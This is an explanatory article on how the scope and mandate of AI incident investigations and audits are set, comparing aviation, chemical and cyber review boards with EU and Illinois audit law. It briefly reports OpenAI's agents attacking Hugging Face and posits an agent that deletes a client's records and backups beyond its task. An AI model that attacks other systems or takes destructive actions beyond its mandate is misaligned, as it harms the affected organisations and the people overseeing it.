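# Scope and mandate of AI incident investigations and independent audits

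## What are the scope and mandate of an investigation or audit, and who sets them?

An AI incident investigation is an inquiry into what happened in an event involving an AI system, and why. An independent audit is an outside examination of an AI developer's claims, systems or practices against stated criteria. Before either begins, someone decides which event or company it will examine, what period it will cover, what material the investigators or auditors may see, and what they may do with their findings. These limits determine much of what anyone learns, and people who read only the findings often don't know what the limits were.

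The mandate is the authority and purpose that a law, a contract or a commissioning body gives to an investigator or auditor. The scope is the subject, period, questions and kinds of conclusion that a particular investigation or audit covers. A formal inquiry states its scope in a document called the terms of reference. Access is the evidence the investigator or auditor may see or test, such as logs, models, training data, staff and sites. People tend to use "scope" for all three, which hides these differences.

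Any one of these can be narrow while the others are wide. For example, European air accident investigators have a narrow purpose. Under *Regulation (EU) No 996/2010* (2010), their sole objective is to prevent future accidents, and they may not apportion blame or liability. But the same law entitles the lead investigator to immediate access to the wreckage, the flight recorders, witnesses, and any relevant records that the airline, the manufacturer or the aviation regulator holds.

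An academic who rates AI companies from their websites can investigate any question but has access to very little information. Most third-party assessments rely on public information and publicly accessible products, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a system of outside audits of the most advanced AI developers. Wide access can also come with a narrow scope. OpenAI gave the evaluation non-profit METR over a thousand transcripts of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, but OpenAI decided which dates were in scope, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Similarly, a regulator whose statute covers every company in a sector may open a case about only one product and one complaint.

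### Investigation, audit and evaluation

A model evaluation is the smallest of the exercises called investigations or audits. Testers give one AI system a set of tasks or provocations and record what it does, such as how often it solves a security puzzle or refuses a dangerous request. Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" more broadly, for any activity that measures or analyses a model, a system or the organisation running it. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that tests before release cover anticipated failures under controlled conditions, and that real use can then produce failures nobody anticipated.

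An audit covers more than a system's behaviour. Brundage and colleagues describe it as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, to give assurance that stated information is accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. Part of the work is verification, which means checking a single claim, such as a company's figure for the computing power it used in training. Before starting, the auditor needs criteria to check against, which may be a regulation, a technical standard or the company's own published promises. If those promises don't cover agents that delete files, a company can pass an audit against them shortly before one of its agents deletes many files. Outsiders easily miss this limit. Financial auditors have long faced the same problem, and Brundage and colleagues use the term "expectations gap" for the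 difference between what the public thinks an audit guarantees (no fraud) and auditors' more limited mandate. An auditor who cannot get the evidence for a conclusion has a scope limitation and must reflect it in the opinion.

An incident investigation starts from an event and works backwards, so it does not need a standard to measure against. Sidhu and colleagues describe the analysis of a single incident as a reconstruction of what happened and why, covering technical, organisational and contextual factors, with the main goal of preventing future incidents. An investigator can therefore conclude that everybody followed the rules and that the rules were bad, which is an awkward conclusion for an auditor.

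What counts as an incident depends on the definition used. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, includes near misses, while a "serious incident" under the EU AI Act requires harm that has occurred. If an agent tries to wipe a hospital's files but fails because it lacks the password, the attempt counts as an incident for the database but does not trigger the Act's duty to report serious incidents.

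Audits and investigations can overlap. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors return after a serious incident to test whether a company's controls worked. Such an audit, like an investigation, would start from an incident.

### Seven dimensions of scope

Seven choices fix what any of these exercises covers. The settings below are typical ones, and a real inquiry usually mixes them.

| Dimension | Narrow setting | Wide setting |
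|---|---|---|
| Who or what the inquiry examines | One version of one model | The developer, its customers, its suppliers and its regulator |
| Period | The hours of the event | From the model's training to the repair |
| Questions | What happened? | Why did nobody prevent it, and would the planned fix work? |
| Evidence | Documents the company selects | Raw logs, the model itself, training records, board minutes, staff |
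| Powers | To ask | To compel witnesses and records |
| Kind of conclusion | Findings of fact | Causes, recommendations, breaches of a rule |
| Publication | A private report to the client | A full public report by a set date |

Strictly speaking, evidence and powers are matters of access and mandate, but they belong on the list because including a question in the scope has no practical effect if nobody can get evidence on it.

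The period an inquiry covers is probably the easiest of the seven to underrate. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) examines failures of AI agents, which are systems that take actions with software tools as well as producing text. It traces these failures to the system, including its training data; to the context, such as the tools the agent could reach or hostile instructions planted in its input; and to errors in handling the task, such as misreading a request. Training may have ended months before the incident, so an inquiry whose period starts on the day of the event will find the misread request but has little chance of finding the training problem, however broad its questions are.

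Investigators also depend on what evidence was kept, and a broad scope is of little use if, for example, the logs were deleted after thirty days. The same three researchers say an investigator needs activity logs, documentation of and access to the system, and information about its tools, and they recommend what developers and deployers should retain.

### Who draws the line

A legislature can set the scope and mandate in advance for a whole class of cases. EU aviation law, for example, requires a safety investigation of every accident or serious incident involving the aircraft it covers, except for some small and unmanned aircraft when nobody died or was seriously injured. It also bars these investigations from assigning blame.

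A regulator or minister can set the scope and mandate case by case, using powers granted by a legislature. In the United Kingdom, a minister who sets up a public inquiry under the *Inquiries Act 2005* must give it terms of reference, which cover the matters the inquiry relates to, any particular facts the panel must determine, and whether it should make recommendations. The panel may use its powers only within those terms. The minister must consult the chair before setting them, and may amend them later if the public interest requires it.

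Consultation can also include individuals and organisations. The Lampard Inquiry, which concerns the deaths of mental health inpatients in Essex, received 61 responses to a consultation on its terms of reference. According to the inquiry's *Terms of Reference FAQs*, its chair considered the responses before proposing terms to the minister, who still made the decision. The minister can also end an inquiry early, after consulting the chair, under section 14 of the Act, which also governed the Infected Blood Inquiry. Otherwise, an inquiry ends when its chair declares the terms of reference fulfilled.

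In AI, the examined company often sets the scope and mandate by contract. Brundage and colleagues write that when developers let outsiders see non-public material, they typically use individually negotiated agreements whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the result. Some agreements include a redaction right, which lets the company remove material from a report before it is published.

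The EU AI Act obliges providers to investigate their own incidents, but according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), it does not specifically require them to report their findings. In practice, this gives providers a lot of room to decide how far to look and whom to tell.

Finally, investigators can set the scope themselves. European air accident authorities decide the extent of each investigation based on the consequences of the accident and the lessons they expect to draw. They may also investigate less serious incidents if they expect to learn from them. The recitals of *Regulation (EU) No 996/2010* also justify this freedom as a way to use investigators cost-efficiently. Brundage and colleagues propose giving AI auditors less freedom. A contract would define the scope, objectives and responsibilities, but the auditor could adjust the scope during the audit, since some important issues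 come to light only then.

Several of these parties usually help set the scope and mandate of the same inquiry. In European aviation, the legislature sets the purpose, the powers, the kind of conclusion and the duty to publish, while the investigating authority decides how extensive the investigation will be. The question of who set the scope therefore needs a separate answer for each row of the table.

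### One deletion, three inquiries

Suppose a small software firm sells an AI agent that maintains its customers' databases. The firm built the agent on a model it rents from a large AI developer. While working for an accountancy practice, the agent deletes six years of client records and their backups. Nobody has yet connected three earlier events. A month before the deletion, the firm gave the agent permission to delete backups, to save on storage. Ten days before, the developer updated the model. The week before, a support engineer saw the agent wipe a test folder and filed a ticket, which nobody answered.

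The firm's insurer recommends an outside reviewer, and the firm hires one. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, describes the job as collecting the user prompts, tool outputs and other inputs, filling in what is missing, and reconstructing the agent's tool calls and decisions, ideally with its full chain of thought (the reasoning the model writes out as it works). The reviewer asks what the agent did, in what order, and why it took "free up space" to include the backups. The reviewer quickly finds the permission because it is in the configuration.

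The paper also recommends that insurers press for the organisational causes to be identified, and cites aviation as the gold standard. But the firm signs the contract, and if that covers only the agent's behaviour on the night, the ticket is out of scope. The reviewer also can't examine the model update, because the developer is not a party to the contract and has no obligation to the reviewer. The accountants may never see the report.

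A no-blame body with powers like those of air accident investigators would examine the same case solely to prevent a recurrence. It would ask which conditions made the deletion likely and how to make another one less likely. The permission, the update and the ticket would all be relevant, and the body could demand records from the developer as well as from the firm. The engineer could talk fairly freely, because under the aviation regulation nobody may use a witness's statement for purposes other than safety investigation unless a court or another competent authority decides that the benefit of disclosure outweighs the harm to this and future investigations. The final report protects the anonymity of the people involved, and the authority must publish it, within twelve months if possible.

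The accountants would not learn whether the firm was negligent or who should compensate them. They might not get an inquiry at all, because nobody was hurt and a body that chooses cases for their lessons may prefer another.

A law enforcer would ask whether somebody broke a rule and whether the evidence would prove it. The enforcer starts with the rule, and the case can end there if none applies. If the agent falls under the EU AI Act's reporting duty, the enforcer has to decide whether losing six years of accounts amounts to "serious harm to property", which lawyers could dispute at length. California's SB 53 defines a critical safety incident in terms of death, bodily injury, catastrophic risk or a model that deceives its own developer, so the deletion would very likely not qualify. Where the EU duty does apply, the enforcer would then ask whether the firm met the reporting deadline, which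 Sidhu and colleagues give as 15 days for incidents of this sort.

The unanswered ticket matters a great deal to the enforcer because it is proof that the firm had a warning. For the same reason, the engineer would be wise to say little until a lawyer arrives. But the enforcer may not examine the model update at all. If the update made the agent more reckless and no rule forbade it, the enforcer has no particular reason to pursue it, and the developer's other customers go on using the same model.

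Halfway through the job, the hired reviewer notices in the configuration files that forty other customers gave the agent the same permission over their backups. The contract covers only one customer. The reviewer has good evidence about one deletion but only a suspicion about the other forty customers, and a firm that gets a wider inquiry than it agreed to may not hire a reviewer next time.

A narrow scope can also serve the public. In July 2026, METR outlined the questions, access and publication that outside investigations of AI misbehaviour call for. It concedes that a full inquiry into root causes could take weeks or months, and that a narrower first one could deliver basic facts sooner, as The Decoder reported in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. But Brundage and colleagues warn that a narrow scope can let a company formally keep its commitments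 while critical risks go unexamined. An investigation limited to one database, for example, could miss the same agent running with the same permissions in forty others. This leaves open when an investigator should keep to a scope set in advance.

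## How wide is the remit of accident investigators in other sectors?

Transport and chemical accident investigators faced this problem decades before AI agents existed. The law gives most of them one narrow purpose, preventing future accidents, but lets them look almost anywhere for causes. They can trace a crash back to a design office, a training budget or the regulator that approved the aircraft.

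Three bodies in the United States have tested that arrangement. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has strong legal powers and has published reports for more than half a century. Congress modelled the Chemical Safety Board (CSB) on the NTSB, but the CSB had to go to court to use its powers. The Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB) investigated computer intrusions with hardly any legal powers and lasted about three years.

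### The purpose clause

In civil aviation, the narrow purpose comes from Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty under which the UN's aviation agency, ICAO, sets common standards. The annex's purpose clause, reproduced in SKYbrary's *ICAO Laws and Regulations* (2022), matches the no-blame rule in the EU's aviation regulation. A British order repeats the clause almost unchanged under the heading *Purpose of the investigation of accidents and incidents*.

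The clause stops investigators from declaring an airline liable, but it doesn't limit how far back they may look. If a pilot misread an instrument because the airline had cut simulator training, the investigation should cover those cuts because they could cause another crash. *Accident Investigators Are the Guardians of Public Safety*, an article in *Air and Space Law*, credits the clause and the investigators' independence with giving them the chance to review crucial evidence at all.

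According to Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*, the country that manufactured the aircraft also takes part in the investigation, and a country that lost citizens may send an expert, who can visit the scene, see the factual information and receive the final report. The deadlines are short by the standards of public inquiries. IATA's *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026) lists 30 days for a preliminary report of the facts so far and 12 months for a public final report, with an interim statement on each anniversary of the accident.

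### What the NTSB must investigate, and what it may choose

American law has much the same effect, although sections 1131 and 1132 of the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation* contain no purpose clause. They require the NTSB to establish the facts, circumstances and "cause or probable cause" of accidents, and a separate rule keeps its conclusions out of damages suits.

The NTSB must investigate every civil aircraft accident. It must also investigate most rail accidents that kill someone or cause substantial property damage, pipeline accidents that do either of these or significantly harm the environment, and major marine casualties in US waters or on US vessels. It chooses which highway accidents to investigate. It may also investigate any other transport accident that it considers catastrophic, that involves "problems of a recurring character", or whose investigation would serve the statute's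 aims. The power to investigate recurring problems would have helped the hired reviewer in the deletion case, whose contract covered one customer but who suspected a problem with forty others.

The NTSB's investigations take priority over those of any other federal agency, except in major marine casualties. Its regulations, which FindLaw reprints, also give it first right of access to the wreckage. Other agencies can still investigate and question witnesses under their own authority, and they may take part in the NTSB's work but not in its decision on probable cause. The main exception is crime. If the Attorney General, after consulting the NTSB's chair, concludes that someone may have caused an accident deliberately, the NTSB must hand the lead to the FBI, though it can continue its own investigation.

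Congress placed the NTSB inside the new Department of Transportation in 1967 and took it out in 1974. The NTSB's *History of The National Transportation Safety Board* quotes Congress's reasoning that no federal agency could investigate accidents properly "unless it is totally separate and independent" from every other. The department writes the rules and runs parts of the transport system, so an honest investigation will sometimes find it at fault. The NTSB can ask the Secretary of Transportation to investigate an accident for it, but only if nobody has alleged misconduct or neglect by the government. The Secretary may join an aircraft investigation when the department's duties require it, but has no say on the probable cause.

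The NTSB can criticise any rule but cannot change it. It issues recommendations, which the recipient may refuse. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorization of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)* (2007) describes a refusal that made some sense. The NTSB wanted child restraints on airliners for children under two. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, replied that some families would drive rather than buy an extra ticket, and driving is arguably more dangerous. An investigator who looks only for ways to prevent a recurrence has no particular reason to consider the risk to families who drive instead.

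Regulators can also move quickly when they agree. In November 2022, within a week of the NTSB's recommendation, the FAA ordered operators to inspect certain lock rings (NTSB, *On FAA Reauthorization*, 2023). The response to the January 2025 collision of an army helicopter with an American Airlines jet near Washington has taken longer. According to the NTSB (2026), its final report contains 74 findings and 50 recommendations, and a bill before the House in March 2026 would have required the transport and defence departments and the FAA to act on them. The Senate had already passed its own bill unanimously, but the chair of the House transport committee objected that one equipment requirement would burden small private aircraft, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Chair Testifies Before Senate Commerce Committee on DCA Crash Investigation*. So an investigation of one collision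 led to recommendations for the military, which the FAA does not regulate, and the NTSB needed Congress to make them binding.

### Companies inside the investigation

The NTSB has about 400 employees and investigates about 2,000 aviation accidents and incidents a year, plus about 500 accidents in other kinds of transport. It could not keep an expert on every aircraft, engine and signalling system, so it borrows experts from the companies involved, as NTSB's *The Party System* describes.

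By law, the FAA is a party to every aviation investigation. The NTSB has complete discretion over which other parties to admit. They are normally firms such as the airline and the manufacturer, and they must have technical knowledge that the NTSB needs. Under NTSB guidance, party status "is a privilege and confers no rights". Lawyers, insurers and anyone with a stake in litigation cannot be parties. The investigation of a major crash may involve more than 100 specialists and as many as a dozen parties, according to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Manual*.

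These specialists work in groups under NTSB chairmen and report to the NTSB. Each chairman writes a factual report, which the parties in the group check for accuracy before it goes into a public file. The companies then leave, and the NTSB's staff do the analysis. The five board members debate the report in a public meeting and vote on the probable cause. The parties may file proposed findings and recommendations, which also become public, but they can't speak to the board during the meeting.

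A manufacturer therefore helps to establish the facts about its own product but has no vote on what they mean. It can still argue about the standard that a finding must meet. In one submission, made available by the FAA (2022), Boeing discusses the standard set by "probable cause" and then rules out the scenarios that, in its view, don't meet it. The Congressional Research Service also reported concern in 2007 about companies lobbying NTSB officials over the scope and wording of findings.

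Salon (1999) objected that the people with the largest potential financial liability for a crash were helping to determine its cause. Its main example was TWA flight 800.

### The study that Boeing did not hand over

TWA flight 800, a Boeing 747, exploded off Long Island in July 1996, killing all 230 people on board. Investigators came to suspect the centre wing fuel tank, and the NTSB asked Boeing to search its records for information about heat in the tank. Boeing's commercial division answered that it had no test data on heat buildup there. Boeing officials also told the NTSB that the tank's temperature could not rise above a certain level, and retreated from that claim only after both organisations ran tests.

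In 1980, Boeing's military division had studied overheating in the same tank on the E-4B, the air force version of the 747. The study concluded that wiring through the tank could create a safety problem in some circumstances, and suggested workarounds such as flying with that tank empty. GAO's *Transportation Safety* (1999), a letter from Congress's audit office to Senator Charles Grassley, describes how the study reached crash investigators. A librarian at a Boeing site in Oklahoma found it in December 1997 during a "housecleaning" effort, and the military division passed it to the air force, which owned it. NTSB staff first heard of it at an air force meeting in March 1999, asked for the full text and got a summary. After Grassley's subcommittee stepped in, they received the whole study in June 1999, nearly three years after the crash.

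The GAO's letter supports a weaker claim than Salon's, which was that Boeing had withheld the study. Boeing's commercial division admitted that it should have found the study in 1996 and blamed human error in the search. Officials in both divisions said that, to their knowledge, nobody had deliberately held it back. The air force said it regarded the study as a matter of operational readiness, with no relevance to the crash. The GAO reported these explanations but did not rule on whether they were true.

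The delay had consequences whichever version is right. The NTSB's chairman and its director of aviation safety told the GAO that the study would have saved valuable time and resources. They added that it might have helped them as early as 1990, when the centre tank of a Boeing 737 also exploded, at Manila airport. Recommendations about fuel tanks might then have come before the TWA 800 accident. This last point is speculation by people who had been kept waiting for the study, but the engineering makes it reasonable.

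What interests me less than the motive, for the question of remit, is

 the exact length of the delay, and neither of them explains how a board with so wide a remit could miss the study. The NTSB had asked the right question of the right company. It also had power to compel an answer, since under section 1113 it can issue subpoenas and take depositions, as PolicyRisk summarises the law. But Boeing ran the search, the search was incomplete, and the NTSB had no way of noticing. METR depended on OpenAI for transcripts in a similar way, without a subpoena to fall back on.

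### What RAND recommended

The NTSB's chairman, Jim Hall, had by then asked RAND, a non-profit research institute, to review how the agency worked. Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues (2000), in *Safety in the Skies*, concluded that the party arrangement works well in most circumstances, although its inherent conflicts of interest may jeopardise an investigation's integrity, or appear to do so. They recommended strengthening the arrangement. RAND also suggested that outsiders, such as claimants and their lawyers, should be able to petition the NTSB to reconsider when a civil lawsuit turns up new evidence.

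RAND saw a serious threat in weaknesses inside the NTSB, including poor training, equipment and facilities, and poor control of information. An agency that lacks expertise of its own can't easily tell when a party's answer is incomplete, which makes the conflict of interest worse. Flight International reported that RAND also called the NTSB "insular" for not using experts from other agencies and universities. Those experts could have given it a second opinion on the companies' claims.

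The evidence for the party system is fairly good but not independent of the NTSB. The agency calls the system the most effective way to investigate major accidents, and its chairman commissioned the RAND review. Still, nobody has shown how an agency of 400 people could examine a modern airliner without help from the people who built it.

RAND's advice also included a "more expansive statement of causation", and this bears directly on the width of the search.

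### How far back "probable cause" reaches

Aviation investigators in the United States have had to name a "probable cause" since the Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938, as the historian Peter Galison notes. Section 1131 does not specify how remote a cause may be, so the board members decide that case by case.

The NTSB's investigation of the 1996 TWA 800 crash extended to a design assumption that was already decades old. The probable cause it adopted in August 2000, quoted in a later NTSB response, was an explosion of the centre wing tank after the flammable mixture of fuel and air inside ignited. The board could not determine the ignition source with certainty. In its findings, published by the FAA (2022), it rejected the theory that a missile hit the aircraft and also addressed a Boeing design practice for parts under three inches long. It named the approach behind the 747's certification as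 a contributing factor, because designers and regulators had relied on keeping every ignition source out of the tank and had accepted flammable vapour inside it. The same assumption applied to other airliners.

Most reports don't go so far. *Distribution of Causes in Selected US Aviation Accident Reports*, an independent analysis of reports from 1996 to 2003, found that investigators attributed more accidents to human error than to any other factor. Many reports also discussed wider problems in management and regulation, but these were more likely to appear as contributory factors than as probable causes. Someone who reads only the probable cause may therefore miss the airline's role in the accident. RAND's recommendation would presumably have helped with this.

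Staff numbers also limit investigations. The statute requires an investigation of every civil aircraft accident, but not a site visit. According to the Congressional Research Service, NTSB investigators went to 322 aviation accidents in 2002 and 219 in 2005. Over the same years, the number of cases they handled mostly or entirely from the office, by telephone and paperwork, rose from 159 to 783. The legal remit did not change during this period. The main airline pilots' union complained that the NTSB tended to overlook human factors, either to save time or because of its budget. The agency replied that it sent people where it expected to find new safety issues, but the Congressional Research Service thought this was hard to judge before visiting the site. These figures are twenty years old, and the current ones may be better or worse.

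### The Chemical Safety Board and a comma

Congress created the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) in the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990. The CSB must determine the "cause or probable cause" of accidental releases that kill or seriously injure someone or do substantial property damage, and it reports publicly with recommendations. The statute limits which accidents the CSB may investigate much more tightly than which causes it may consider. An accidental release is an unexpected emission of a hazardous substance into the open air from a "stationary source". The CSB may not investigate "marine oil spills, which the National Transportation Safety Board is authorized to investigate".

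On 20 April 2010, gas from the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico reached the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon and exploded, killing eleven people. The worst offshore oil spill in US history followed. The CSB sent five subpoenas to Transocean, the rig's owner, asking for answers and records, including documents from Transocean's internal investigation. BP and other companies cooperated, according to *Statement by CSB Chairperson Rafael Moure-Eraso*. Transocean did not fully comply, arguing that the CSB had no jurisdiction because a floating rig that moves under its own power is not stationary and because the disaster was a marine oil spill.

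The Fifth Circuit court of appeals ruled for the CSB by two votes to one in September 2014. In *United States of America v. Transocean Deepwater Drilling, Incorporated*, Judge Reavley (2014) accepted that the rig was a vessel in maritime law, but held that the Clean Air Act's definition of a stationary source decided the matter. The well, the pipe and the rig together met that definition because the rig had stayed over the same well for about two months and its thrusters were meant to hold it there.

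The court accepted that the CSB was investigating the gas release and explosion that came before the oil spill. Transocean also argued that, because of the comma before "which", the clause merely adds a remark about marine oil spills in general, so the CSB could investigate none of them. Reavley conceded that he might agree if the sentence stood alone. But Congress had used "which" loosely elsewhere in the same passage, and had told the CSB and the NTSB to coordinate, which would make little sense if their fields never overlapped. He read the sentence as excluding only those spills that the NTSB may investigate. The NTSB had no authority over this one because the rig was drilling at the time and was not transporting anything.

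Judge Jones dissented sharply, writing that calling a vessel a stationary source was like holding that "a pig is a pony". A helicopter can hover over one spot, but nobody would call it stationary. She also pointed out that in the twenty years since its creation, the CSB had never tried to investigate in connection with an offshore oil spill, and she accused the majority of helping it expand into an area that Congress had denied it. Her stronger argument was the practical one that if jurisdiction depends on how still a vessel was, the parties can dispute the facts again in every future case.

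The ordinary meaning of "stationary" does favour her, I think most readers would agree

The statutory definition also covers "substance emitting stationary activities", and drilling into one spot on the seabed fits that fairly well. AP's *Court* reported that the full court declined to rehear the case by nine votes to six, so the CSB won, but the argument was not settled.

The CSB first served subpoenas in 2010 and 2011, according to *Statement from Chairperson Rafael Moure-Eraso* (Moure-Eraso, 2014). A district judge ordered Transocean to comply in March 2013, and the appeal lasted until September 2014. The four-year dispute was over whether the CSB could investigate at all, and nobody disputed how deeply it could investigate if it had that authority. The CSB's last volumes on Macondo, published in 2016, covered the companies' safety management and federal regulation of offshore drilling.

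The CSB can also widen an inquiry by asking another organization to investigate. After the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, it urged BP to set up the independent panel that examined safety culture at all of the company's US refineries.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

President Biden created the Cyber Safety Review Board by executive order in May 2021, and the Department of Homeland Security ran it. It could review significant cyber incidents at the request of the president or the Secretary of Homeland Security. Its members came from federal agencies and from technology and security companies. Industry representatives therefore sat on the body that reached the conclusions, whereas the NTSB excludes the outside parties to its investigations from the analysis.

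The executive chose the subject of each review. Under the order, the first review was to cover the intrusion campaign best known for the compromise of SolarWinds software, but the board instead reviewed a flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of open-source software.

The US Cyber Safety Review Board's third report, on an intrusion into Microsoft Exchange Online in 2023, is the most relevant here. Hackers whom the board linked to the Chinese state had obtained a Microsoft signing key, created in 2016, and used it to forge credentials for email accounts. They read the mail of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. The State Department noticed the intrusion and told Microsoft, which had missed it.

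The US Cyber Safety Review Board looked beyond the stolen key that let hackers into Microsoft's email service in 2023. It asked why a key from 2016 still worked. Microsoft had stopped replacing such keys by hand after the process caused a large outage, and had not automated it. The board compared Microsoft with other cloud providers and found they had controls that Microsoft lacked. It also criticised Microsoft for leaving an inaccurate public explanation uncorrected for months. In April 2024 the board concluded that the company's "security culture was inadequate and requires an overhaul". It wanted the chief executive and directors to take charge of the changes and publish a plan with dates.

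The board based that conclusion partly on an incident outside its review. In January 2024 Microsoft disclosed a separate intrusion by a different state's hackers. The board noted that it had no remit to investigate this intrusion but cited it as a further sign of the same weakness. Strictly speaking this was mandate drift, but it was mild and the board was open about it. The first intrusion supports the conclusion without the second.

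The CSRB had no subpoena power, so it relied on companies to volunteer their records and staff. Microsoft cooperated, but the board never learned how the hackers got the key because Microsoft did not know either. A subpoena would not have helped in that case, but it would have mattered with a less willing company. In 2023, the Department of Homeland Security asked Congress for a law that would make the board permanent and give it a limited power to compel evidence, but Congress did not pass one.

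In January 2025, in the first days of the new Trump administration, the department dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the CSRB's. The board was partway through reviewing Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies.

### Which features depend on statute

| | NTSB | CSB | CSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Act of Congress | Act of Congress | Executive order |
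| Trigger | A list of accidents that it must investigate, plus others that it selects | A harmful release into the air from a stationary source | A significant cyber incident that the president or the Secretary of Homeland Security wants reviewed |
| Compulsory powers | Subpoenas, depositions, first access to wreckage | Subpoenas, which it may need a court to enforce | None |
| Causal reach in practice | Design, management, certification and the regulator | Management of safety and regulation | Corporate security culture |
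| Output | Public report with probable cause and recommendations | Public report with probable cause and recommendations | Public report with findings and recommendations |

Congress defined what triggers an NTSB or CSB investigation and gave both agencies compulsory powers. It also gave the NTSB priority over other agencies and separated it from the regulator. A company can dispute the wording of these provisions, as Transocean did. The NTSB's party system depends much less on statute. The law guarantees government agencies a place, but the NTSB decides which companies take part and could presumably redesign the system without Congress.

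How far back investigators trace causes depends less on their statute than on the people on the board, their budget and the quality of the evidence. The NTSB and the CSB work from the same few words about cause, which set no limit on how far back an investigation can go. The CSRB had no statute, yet it traced an intrusion to the attitudes of a company's leadership, which is further than most NTSB reports go. All three boards have had a narrow purpose and searched widely for causes, although the CSRB came closer to assigning blame than Annex 13 would allow.

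A statutory mandate also matters when investigators become inconvenient. If an NTSB report takes more than two years, the agency must explain the delay to two committees of Congress and report its progress every 90 days until it finishes. By contrast, no law required anyone to finish the CSRB's review of the telephone companies.

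## What do AI laws require auditors and investigators to cover?

Lawmakers have written much more about AI audits than about AI investigations. The European Union requires yearly audits of the largest online services, which now include ChatGPT. Illinois will require yearly audits of the largest AI developers from 2028. California has made rules for AI auditors but doesn't require anyone to hire one, and New York City has required audits of hiring software since 2023. After an incident, the law usually requires a company to tell the authorities quickly. The company then works out the cause itself, and none of these laws creates an investigator like the NTSB.

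### The EU's platform audits reach a chatbot

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's law on online platforms, written with social networks, marketplaces and search engines in mind. Its strictest duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a "very large online search engine", so these duties apply to it, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply (Slaughter and May, *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*, 2026). ChatGPT, which had reported 159 million monthly users in the EU, is the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA (The Next Web, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*, 2026).

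Article 37, reprinted in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires designated providers to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks compliance with the Act's whole chapter on due diligence, which includes a duty to assess and reduce "systemic risks" such as the spread of illegal content. The auditor also checks compliance with any codes of conduct the provider has signed. The audit opinion is positive, positive with comments, or negative. After either of the last two, the provider has a month to set out how it will act on the auditor's recommendations or justify not acting on them.

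The provider chooses the auditor, within limits. An auditor may not have sold the provider other services related to the audited matters in the twelve months before the audit, and must promise not to do so in the twelve months after it. An auditor also may not audit the same provider for more than ten years in a row or charge a fee that depends on the result.

After that choice, the provider has little control over the scope. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which sets the detailed rules, requires the provider and auditor to sign an agreement that lists every obligation under audit. The auditor must attach the agreement to the report and disclose any later changes to it. Each audit period starts where the last one ended, so a provider can't leave out a bad quarter. The auditor chooses the methods and has access to staff, premises and test environments.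 It can also demand more information at any point, including data that contractors hold. METR, by contrast, had to work with the dates that OpenAI chose for the Hugging Face investigation.

The weak point is the audit standard, which the regulation bases on the benchmarks that the provider uses to monitor its own compliance. Suppose a platform sets a target of handling most reports of illegal content within five days and meets it. An auditor who thinks five days is far too slow can say so, but under the regulation's recitals the opinion should then be "positive with comments", which still counts as compliance. The auditor can't fail the platform on this ground, though the Commission can read the comment and open its own case.

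That leaves the company some influence over the result, though much less than it would have over a private contract. The regulation also sensibly requires the report to explain why auditors were unable to examine any element they could not cover.

The public may not be able to read a DSA audit of ChatGPT until early 2028. The first audit period begins four months after the Commission notifies the provider, so around the turn of the year. The report is due within a year of that, and the DSA allows up to three more months for publication. The audit will cover ChatGPT as a search engine, so agents that attack another company from inside OpenAI's own testing environment probably fall outside it. That boundary is uncertain, and in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) expect the Commission's supervision to settle many of the open questions only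 over the coming months.

### Illinois audits a company against its own framework

Illinois's audit requirement applies to AI developers themselves. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records that SB 315 passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, and that the governor signed it on 6 July 2026. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) calls it the first state law to require third-party audits of AI models and finds it otherwise very similar to the laws in California and New York. Advocates had wanted the same requirement in those two states, but neither final law included it, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

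The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each "large frontier developer" to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies. These developers are companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and whose group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

The auditor checks the developer mainly against the developer's own "frontier AI framework," which the Act requires it to publish. The framework describes how the company approaches ten matters, including the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous, the mitigations the company then applies, the security of unreleased models, and the risks of using its models internally. It addresses catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or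 serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The risk must also involve the model doing one of a few listed things, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

If a developer sets its danger threshold very high, the auditor can still confirm that it defined, published and followed a threshold. The Act does not require the auditor to assess whether the threshold was a good one. An auditor might address this through the other compulsory part of the report, a "detailed assessment" of internal controls, which has to cover whether the senior people responsible have real authority. The Act doesn't define internal controls, so an ambitious auditor could interpret the phrase much more broadly than a cautious one.

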